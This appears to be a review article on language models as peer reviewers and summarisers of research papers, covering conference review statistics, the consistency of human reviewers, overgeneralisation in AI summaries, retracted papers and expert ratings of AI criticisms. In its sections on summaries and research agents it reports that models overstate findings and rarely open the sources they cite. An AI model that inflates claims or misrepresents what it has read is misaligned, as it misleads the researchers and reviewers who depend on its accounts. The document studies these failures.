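# AI systems as reviewers and summarisers of academic papers: reliability, bias and human oversight

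## How peer review works and where AI enters it

Peer review is the assessment of research by other specialists in its field, usually before a journal or conference publishes it or a funder pays for it. Some editors sought outside opinions as early as the nineteenth century, but the practice became common only in the middle of the twentieth. Since about 2023, language models (AI systems trained on text that produce text in response to instructions, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini) have been able to process a full manuscript and produce text in the form of a referee's report. Researchers use them to summarise papers and help write reviews, some conferences and journals have begun to use them officially, and some reviews are now written entirely by a model. The value of this output depends on which part of the review process it replaces.

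### From submission to decision

A paper submitted to a journal goes first to an editor, who may reject it without outside advice, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise the editor sends it to reviewers, typically two or three, chosen for their knowledge of the subject and their independence from the authors. Each reviewer writes a report on the paper's strengths and problems and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor weighs the reports and makes the decision. Journals rarely accept a paper without any changes.

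In computer science, conferences fill much of the role that journals fill in other fields. They review full papers, and a paper at a leading conference can count for as much as a journal article. Everyone submits by the same deadline. The timetable for the 2027 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) is a fair example. Full papers were due on July 28, 2026, and each went to three reviewers. Papers with sufficiently negative reviews were rejected in September, with no chance for the authors to reply. The rest could receive up to five reviews in all. Their authors had a week in October to respond, and the committee then discussed the papers before final decisions on November 30. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names.

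An area chair is a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a paper and recommends a decision, much as a journal editor does. The area chair finds reviewers, checks the quality of their reviews, guides their discussion and writes a "meta-review" that explains the recommendation. Senior area chairs try to keep standards consistent across area chairs, and a few program chairs run the whole process. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs. Some of the reviewers had to take part because ICML requires qualified authors to review as a condition of submitting.

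A conference review combines written comments with numerical scores. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2021 review form of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which had fields for a summary, a main review, an overall score from 1 to 10 and the reviewer's confidence from 1 to 5. The overall score combines judgements of correctness (whether convincing evidence supports the main claims) and significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) draws this distinction in explaining its submission policies for 2027. Its chairs call correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance entirely subjective.

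Grant review works in much the same way. A funder recruits a panel of reviewers, often before the applications arrive, the panel assesses the proposals, and an official of the funder makes the award. The main difference is that the proposed work hasn't been done yet, so the reviewers assess a plan rather than results.

### The growth in submissions

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI submissions grew from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in a single year, and that the conference had to recruit over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) counted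 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four per reviewer. A social-media post by Hiemstra (2026) gives an unofficial figure of about 60,000 submissions for the following year.

Journals are under the same strain, though less dramatically. Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reports that ScholarOne, a system many journals use to handle manuscripts, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, up 7% on 2024, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) reports that desk rejections rose 72% between 2022 and 2025 while all decisions rose 43%, which suggests that many of the extra submissions are weak. Reviewers have not kept up. According to *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (NISO, 2026), ScholarOne's reviewer pool has grown 54%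 since 2018, but invitations to review have more than doubled and the share accepted has fallen from 43% to 22%. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter from a journal that declined a paper unread because the journal lacked the capacity to review it.

AI contributes to the shortage of reviewers and is also a proposed remedy. The ICLR chairs point out that much of the growth in machine learning predates tools capable of doing research, and that a field with many more newcomers than experts will run short of reviewers even without AI. But they add that current systems can generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot verify any of the main claims. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. For 2027, the conference limited each author to 20 papers, and newcomers without a qualified reviewer among their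 co-authors to one.

### How a language model turns a PDF into a review

Before language models could handle whole manuscripts, researchers mostly built programs for narrower tasks, such as predicting a paper's score or whether a conference would accept it. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, date the first credible full reviews to around 2023. The simplest method, which any reviewer with a chatbot can still use, takes a single instruction. Software extracts the text from the PDF, the user adds a request for a review, and the model produces a summary, strengths, weaknesses and perhaps a score in one pass. Without a search tool or a way to run code, the model relies on patterns from its training when it describes earlier work, and it cannot test calculations by running them. Wu and colleagues describe the typical result as generic, too positive and often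 in the wrong format.

One remedy is further training. OpenReviewer, for instance, is a small open model trained on 79,000 expert reviews. The other is to divide the work into stages, as in the system AAAI used for its 2026 conference. Software first converts the PDF into plain text with marked-up equations and tables. The model receives both versions, because conversion can garble the parts a reviewer most needs to check. It then examines the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, each of which can draw on the results of earlier ones. For evaluations and correctness, it can run Python code to test a formula or snippet, and for significance it can search the web for related work. In three further steps, the model compiles its findings into a draft, checks the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and produces a revised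 review. A second automated check then flags possible problems for a person to inspect.

Newer systems leave more of the sequence to the model. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran models as agents, which choose their own next step, and gave them access to the manuscript, supplementary files, figures and source code. Each agent could make at most five criticisms, each a distinct point about one aspect of the paper, and had to give evidence for each. One criticism of a chemistry paper was that a core calculation could fail when its inputs became nearly redundant. As evidence, the agent cited a sentence from the manuscript, the line of submitted code that lacked a safeguard, and the software library's manual.

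The same model can therefore produce different reviews depending on its instructions, tools and source material. A staged system may work well even if a single instruction gave a poor result, and a hurried reviewer who pastes in a PDF may not get a review as good as one from an agent with the source code.

### Degrees of delegation

People also delegate very different amounts of the work to AI. A reviewer, an editor or an ordinary reader may have a model summarise a paper, then judge the paper themselves based on a summary that may be wrong or incomplete. Having a model polish a review goes slightly further, because it changes the text that authors receive, but the points are still the reviewer's own. These are the most common uses. In a survey that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran after ICML 2026, 73.8% of reviewers who reported how they used models said they used them for polishing, 66.5% for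 understanding the paper and 37.5% for going through related work.

A review that a person writes with such help is an AI-assisted review, while an AI review is one whose content a model produced, whoever submits it. In practice the two overlap, because a reviewer may ask a model for a list of weaknesses, keep four and reword them. ICML's more permissive policy for 2026 forbade asking a model for strengths or weaknesses but allowed help with comprehension and prose.

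A model can also comment on a person's review, for example by flagging a vague remark so that the reviewer can revise it. ICLR tried this in 2025, in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives feedback to authors instead. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) promised that this feedback would arrive before the deadline and that no reviewer or area chair would see it. Authors may revise their paper in response, but the feedback has no formal part in the decision to accept or reject it.

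An AI review can be added to the human reviews, so that the people deciding on a paper can also consider the model's criticisms. AAAI did this in 2026, when each paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human ones. No human reviewer was replaced. An AI review can also take the place of a human one, either because a journal openly arranges it or because a reviewer quietly submits a model's output as their own. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, note that earlier researchers recommended AI only as a supplement. Their own comparison favoured the AI reviews, and they discuss how journals might respond.

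At the far end, the model's output determines the outcome. Wu and colleagues describe research systems that draft meta-reviews and simulate the final decision. AAAI ruled this out in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025): "All decisions are left to humans". That formal position matters, but people can still delegate more than it suggests. An area chair with dozens of papers and little time may adopt the recommendation in the AI review. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

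### How consistent human reviewers are

A natural way to test an AI review is to check whether it agrees with human reviews of the same paper. This works only if human verdicts are stable, which NeurIPS has tested twice.

In 2014 the program chairs of the NeurIPS conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees disagreed on 43 of them. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. If the conference had repeated its reviewing with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

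The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If each committee had accepted papers by lottery at the actual average rate of 22.7%, they would be expected to disagree on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The committees agreed more often than a lottery would, but their result was closer to a lottery than to full agreement. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special notice, and agreed on three. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated disagreement between two committees from ICLR data and, with three reviewers per paper, matched the 2021 figure.

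Some of this is plain error. One committee would find an incorrect proof or close prior work that the other had missed. More of it seems to be difference of opinion. When the chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses put the split down to a borderline paper that could have gone either way, and only 7% conceded that the other committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence estimated the share of opinion directly. Their model divides each score into three parts:

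*score = quality all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal view of this paper*

A model fitted to about 6,000 review scores from 2014 gave variances of 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for reviewer leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. After the chairs corrected for leniency, personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variance. Scores correlated significantly with citations seven years later among rejected papers, but not among 414 accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

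These are machine learning conferences, and other fields may differ, but there is little sign that journals do better. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites a pooled estimate of agreement between journal reviewers of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement with humans is thus a weak test of an AI review. A model that reproduced one committee's accepted list would still disagree with about half of the other's. Raw agreement rates can also be misleadingly high. In 2021 the two committees gave the same verdict on 77.0% of papers, while a program that rejected every paper unread would have matched a committee 77.3% of the time. Nor does agreement show that a verdict is right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent. Kim, Yoon and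 colleagues add that two reviews can reach the same verdict while naming entirely different problems, which are what an author has to act on.

### Accuracy, omission, bias and repeatability

It is better to ask about several properties separately, because a review or summary can do well on one and badly on another.

A review is accurate if its statements about the paper are true. A criticism is accurate if the problem it describes exists, even if that problem is trivial. Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore had experts rate correctness first, then significance, then whether the evidence was sufficient.

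An omission is a failure to mention something that matters, such as a study's limitation in a summary or a fatal flaw in a review. Other accurate criticisms do not make up for missing a fatal flaw. People omit a great deal. In one experiment that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, journal reviewers found on average two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript.

Bias is error that is consistently in one direction. It may favour certain authors, as when reviewers at a computer science conference who could see names and affiliations were more likely to accept papers from famous people and prestigious universities. It may also affect all papers alike, as with score inflation, where ratings are higher than those human reviewers give the same papers, and overgeneralisation, where summaries regularly present findings as applying more widely than the papers do. Averaging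 more reviews from the same source reduces random scatter but does not remove bias.

Repeatability is whether the same paper gets the same assessment a second time. The NeurIPS experiments measured this for committees of people, but did not show which committee was right. For a language model, a researcher can measure it easily by running the same instruction on the same paper again. The result holds only for the version tested, since verdicts may shift when a company replaces the model with another version, which is called version drift.

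## Accuracy and omissions in AI summaries of papers

An AI summary can mislead even when every sentence in it has some basis in the paper. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied one way this happens, overgeneralisation. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, four chosen in January 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2) and six newer ones tested in March 2025 (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek). The source texts were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

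Two coders read the conclusions of every text, original or summary, and classed them as "generalised" if they contained a generic claim, a result in the present tense or a recommendation to act. A generic claim attributes a finding to a whole category without any quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". The present tense counted because the past tense ties a result to the people in the study. A recommendation might be that doctors should offer a certain therapy. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 of the texts, and agreement was high (0.79 to 0.95 out of 1, after correction for chance).

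The results are clearest for the medical abstracts, because only 20 of the 100 originals had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries had one after a plain request and after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
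| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Telling the models to be accurate roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this effect to a person trying not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and many chat interfaces do not let users change this setting.

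Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries because its conclusions did not differ significantly from those of the abstracts. This recommendation is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the original authors, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

The effect was much smaller for abstracts from science journals, where 88 of the 100 originals already had a generalised conclusion and GPT-4 Turbo's summaries raised the count only to 91. The older models, the only ones that summarised these abstracts, therefore broadened conclusions mainly where the originals were narrow. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the original text and did not judge whether the broader claim was true. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* blurs this distinction by calling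 the conclusions "inaccurate" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the increase over the original abstracts for a single model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, with the instruction that produced its worst result.

The study compared the models with *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new articles for other experts. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The difference in frequency was smaller, because odds overstate the contrast when an outcome is common (65% is a little over three times 20%, but the odds are more than seven times as high). *Journal Watch* is also a high standard for comparison, and university press offices, which have reasons to promote their universities' research, might do no better than the models.

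### From one trial to a general claim

One of the medical abstracts concerned dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The authors concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than placebo at improving blood-sugar control through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. The drug had no effect on their body mass index. In LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary, dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes.

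The summary overgeneralises by changing "was" to "is", which shifts the claim from the people in one trial to young people with the disease in general, and by replacing "better than placebo" with "effective", which drops the comparison. It also omits the two doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of any effect on BMI. These omissions overlap with the overgeneralisation, because dropping the time limit helps make the claim too broad. "Safe" is an addition, since the paper's conclusion mentions only blood sugar and BMI, and a reader would need the trial's data on side effects to know whether it is justified. A plainly false statement would contradict the paper, for example by claiming that the drug lowered BMI.

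A study designed to detect one of these faults can miss the others. For example, Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would not flag a summary that kept the past tense but left out a serious side effect.

### The test by Science's press team

*Can ChatGPT help science writers* (Eisenstadt, 2025) describes a year-long experiment with a similar task under working conditions, begun in December 2023 by SciPak, the press team for *Science* and its sister journals. SciPak's writers already summarised forthcoming papers for journalists. After a paper came out, Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the study, had ChatGPT Plus summarise it in response to three prompts: one for a general summary, one for a version that journalists could follow, and one based on SciPak's own template. The writer who had covered the paper then rated each version from 1 to 5 on whether the team could use it and how compelling it was. Eisenstadt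 concluded that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

Eisenstadt gave examples in an interview with The Last Word on Nothing, *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*. One paper found a correlation between a higher BMI in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia. ChatGPT Plus suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds", which presents the correlation as causal. It made that error several times. It did better with review articles and commentaries, in which a human expert had already interpreted the research. When the team asked it to summarise two studies together, it covered only one.

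The ratings alone are weak evidence, because the writers knew which text came from the machine and were comparing it with their own work. The system is also about three years old. The causal headline is more informative because anyone can check it against the paper.

### Whether newer models still overstate

Companies have since replaced all the models in these two studies. Current models still overstate findings, though by very different amounts. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini Deep Research. Each system searched for sources and wrote a long report with citations, which is harder than summarising one paper because the sources may disagree. The researchers call a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but the whole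 conclusion is stronger or broader than they justify.

Models did most of the checking. One model extracted the main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support while another searched for limits and counter-evidence. A judge model then compared the conclusion with the evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (severely misleading or invented), with 3 or more counting as materially smoothed. On a set of 65 research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for Sol, 29% for Luna, 52% for Opus 5.5, 60% for Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. On each of the four question sets, at most about 2% of each system's conclusions scored 5.

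The shares are probably more useful for comparing systems than as absolute rates, because a person who rescored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's material flags. But the differences between systems are large, and the examples show familiar errors. One report stated that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training models across separate institutions, although the evidence showed that the method only reduced the problem and that performance still suffered.

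This is partly because the agents seldom opened their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Otherwise they relied on search results, which for Luna were typically snippets of under 600 characters. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to avoid asking for accuracy therefore looks dated, since they simply told models to avoid inaccuracies, and those models were from 2025 or earlier.

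Access to the full text also matters because abstracts tend to make bolder claims than the papers they introduce, so a summary that is faithful to the abstract can still overstate the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of an article. In six of eight journals, the claim was rated weakest in the discussion section, where authors usually explain their doubts. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, because he wanted to know how strong the claims would appear to a model.

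Abstracts may be getting less cautious too. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This is consistent with authors' use of models removing caution, but does not prove it. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated generic scientific claims more highly than either scientists or laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human participants did not. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI tools shifted the meaning of text when asked only to correct its grammar. The same could happen when a model polishes a review.

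### What models leave out

Some research on summarising general text is more favourable to the models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reviews studies in which people preferred model summaries to human ones and found fewer invented statements in them. It argues that the comparison is unfair, because human writers often add background on purpose and some scoring methods count that as invention. Readers' preferences are also a poor guide to omissions, because someone who has not read the source may well prefer a summary that leaves out the complications.

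In medicine, *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored three models' summaries of clinical trials, written for several audiences. On a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), the summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy. The factual errors were usually wrong or imprecise numbers. The intended audience made little difference. One person scored 51 pairs of outputs, so the averages are rough. Singha Roy and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which summaries of medical evidence omitted details such as the subtype of a disease, which made the results seem to apply to more patients than they did.

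*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, published in August 2026, gives more detail on omissions. The researchers, mostly from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, hope to use models to search the literature for microbes that may cause cancer. They used 24 papers on whether a virus similar to mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. For each paper, three experts from a panel of seven answered questions about its methods, reliability and findings. In November 2025, GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same questions.

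The researchers treated each model as another expert and checked whether its answers reduced agreement within the group. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano did not reduce it, which is a strong result, although 24 papers are too few to prove that they are as good as experts. The two Gemini models did reduce it, mostly because they were too lenient. For example, one paper only compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro counted it as supporting 8 of the 10 criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash counted it as supporting all 10.

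Omissions were much more common than false statements in the written answers. The researchers compared 75 answers from each model with the experts' combined answers. They recorded 67 omissions for GPT-5 and 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no invented or distorted statements for either. Of the smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash made two such errors and GPT-5 Nano made seven. In one case, GPT-5 Nano wrongly reported that a study lacked proper controls and treated this as a critical flaw.

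These omissions need careful interpretation because an omission was anything an expert had included and the model had not, and the experts often differed among themselves about what to include. Each model also made 51 to 62 additions that were true to the paper but missing from the experts' answers. Most omissions were minor. The serious ones were concentrated in questions about methods, where models often failed to comment on the sample size, did not mention the country of the study, and were less likely than experts to point out possible errors or missing information.

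Contradictions within a paper were harder still to identify. Given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of the 13 that a human evaluator had found, and the other two models found none. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. Technical problems kept Gemini 2.5 Pro out of this second test. The researchers attribute the difference to input length. That may be right, but supplying the passages also showed the models where to look, and the full papers had come with a long questionnaire, so the test does not isolate length. In the full papers, GPT-5 also found five genuine contradictions that the evaluator had missed, and reported two that were not real.

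### Retracted papers

After a journal retracts a paper, the abstract and older copies remain in circulation, often with no mention of the retraction. A model that works only from these texts may have no indication that the paper was retracted.

The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a 2025 study in which Mike Thelwall's team gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or disputed articles and asked it to rate their quality. The team made each request 30 times, and none of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or serious concerns. ChatGPT rated most of the articles highly. The team chose not to ask about retraction because an ordinary user wouldn't.

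Asking models directly whether an article had been retracted helped only a little. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 well-known articles that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B in 88%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. Given the full text of articles in good standing, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers. The models also could not have worked out which papers deserved retraction by looking for flaws. When asked about "clear errors" in ordinary published articles, Gemma 3 27B reported some in at least 97% of the articles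 from every journal.

In 2025, AI tools with web access still identified retracted papers unevenly, even though retraction notices are public. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, and asked whether the article had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles, and Claude did so for 7. Three tools marketed specifically for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not get all five right for any article. The scoring was strict, as a reply that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. But each tool also included between 2 and 8 of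 the retracted articles in its topic overviews with no warning. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 chatbots could not reliably pick out the retracted papers from a list of 132 and gave different answers when asked again.

AI summaries may fail to mention that a paper has been retracted, even when the user uploads the PDF. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay uploaded a little-known retracted paper to ChatGPT, using OpenAI's o3 model, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both summarised it without a warning, even when he used the version with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. He tested only one paper and two models from 2025, and he notes that asking explicitly about retraction could get a model to report the stamp. For reviewers, the risk is mostly in the references,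 because a new manuscript may depend on a retracted paper and a model's summary of the earlier research may not mention the retraction.

### Reading the summary in place of the paper

Readers are less likely to catch an omission in a summary than a false statement. A false statement may conflict with something they already know, and if they are suspicious they can check it against the paper. But if a summary leaves out the sample size, or the fact that the study was in mice, only someone who knows the paper will notice. Eisenstadt had this in mind when she asked the original writers, rather than independent judges, to rate ChatGPT's summaries.

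This matters a great deal in peer review, since many reviewers use models to understand papers. A summary does limited harm if reviewers also read the paper, because they can check one against the other. If they read only the summary, they can miss the details they are supposed to judge, such as the sample size, the choice of controls and the limitations the authors reported. They may then accept a claim that the evidence does not support, or criticise the authors for leaving out something that is in the paper. For example, a reviewer who saw only LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide would have no reason to ask whether 26 weeks is long enough to call a drug safe.

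A summary from a second model is unlikely to supply what the first left out. In the microbial oncogenesis study, the models tended to omit the same information, and their written answers resembled one another much more than the experts' answers did. Specific questions about particular passages are more promising, since GPT-5 found 12 contradictions instead of 1 when it received the right extracts. But the researchers could choose those extracts only because a person had already read the papers and found the contradictions.

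## Expert ratings of AI and human reviews

The most direct way to compare AI and human reviews is to have people who know the subject read and rate both. This avoids assuming that the human verdict is right, which the NeurIPS experiments showed to be a poor assumption. But the ratings depend heavily on the judges' knowledge and on exactly what they rate. The two most detailed studies, both from 2026, differ on these points and reach opposite conclusions about whether models or people make more false criticisms.

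### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the journal had released the referees' reports and the authors had posted the pre-review manuscript, so the models could review the same version as the referees. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers as agents. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the agents could not look up the final paper or the reports.

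They then divided the human reviews into separate criticisms and recruited 45 scientists from 25 institutions, who rated the human and AI criticisms of papers in their own subfields. The rating took 469 hours, or a little over four hours each time a scientist assessed a paper.

The scientists rated each criticism in three steps. They first decided whether it was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If it was correct, they rated its significance: 2 if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it was a minor matter such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. If it scored at least 1, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism earned full marks only if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

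Each scientist also picked the best and the worst human reviewer of the paper. The table compares these two with the models. The columns for significance and evidence cover only criticisms that passed the earlier steps.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
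| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on full marks by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The smaller leads of the other two models could easily be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

The models did this even though more of their criticisms were incorrect or unclear: about 14% for GPT-5.2, 16% for Claude and 18% for Gemini, against 8% for the top-rated human. Their correct criticisms were more often important, which made up for the errors. A reviewer who is sometimes wrong but usually raises important points can therefore have a higher share of criticisms with full marks than one who is reliably right about minor points. Authors might not prefer the first reviewer, since they have to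 answer the false criticisms too.

The models could make at most five criticisms per paper. The human reviewers had no such limit and made 8.8 on average. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider this a stricter test for the models, but the limit may also help the models, because a reviewer who can make only five criticisms will leave out typos.

Later evidence suggests that any such effect is not large. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen, the share of criticisms with full marks stayed at about 95%, although a model did the rating that time.

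The limit affected how much useful criticism each review contained. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the top-rated humans and 259 times to criticisms by GPT-5.2. This may explain why GPT-5.2 did less well when they judged whole reviews. They rated its review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of assessments. For each of the other two models, the figure was a little under a third. But this is a demanding standard for a single AI review, because the top-rated human was the best of about three, chosen by the same scientist who rated the criticisms.

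Two scientists independently rated 27 of the papers, and they agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. As with the NeurIPS committees, the raw rate is misleadingly high, here because most criticisms are correct. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa was only 0.28, which implies that chance would have produced agreement about 80% of the time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most answers fall in one category, and it was 0.82. Still, experts in the same subfield often disagreed about which criticisms were false. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between models and people. Prejudice against AI could create one, and the raters could probably recognise the AI reviews, which followed a fixed format of claim, quotation and comment.

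### Criticisms that no human raised

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also measured critique overlap, or how far two reviews of the same paper raise the same problems. They counted two criticisms as similar only if they made the same point about the same part of the paper. If one reviewer wants error bars on a figure and another dislikes its colours, their criticisms are not similar. Because there were 65,704 pairs to compare, the researchers used GPT-5.4. It agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set, and they corrected the totals for its known error rates.

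About 26% of the AI criticisms (margin of error 16% to 35%) matched nothing in the reviews by the paper's official referees, usually three people. These new criticisms were nearly as likely to be correct as the others (82% against 84%) but less likely to be highly significant, and 48% of them earned full marks. So roughly one AI criticism in eight was both new and fully useful, or about one for every two AI reviews. A fourth human referee would also have found something new, because on average only 25.8% of one referee's criticisms also appeared in another's report.

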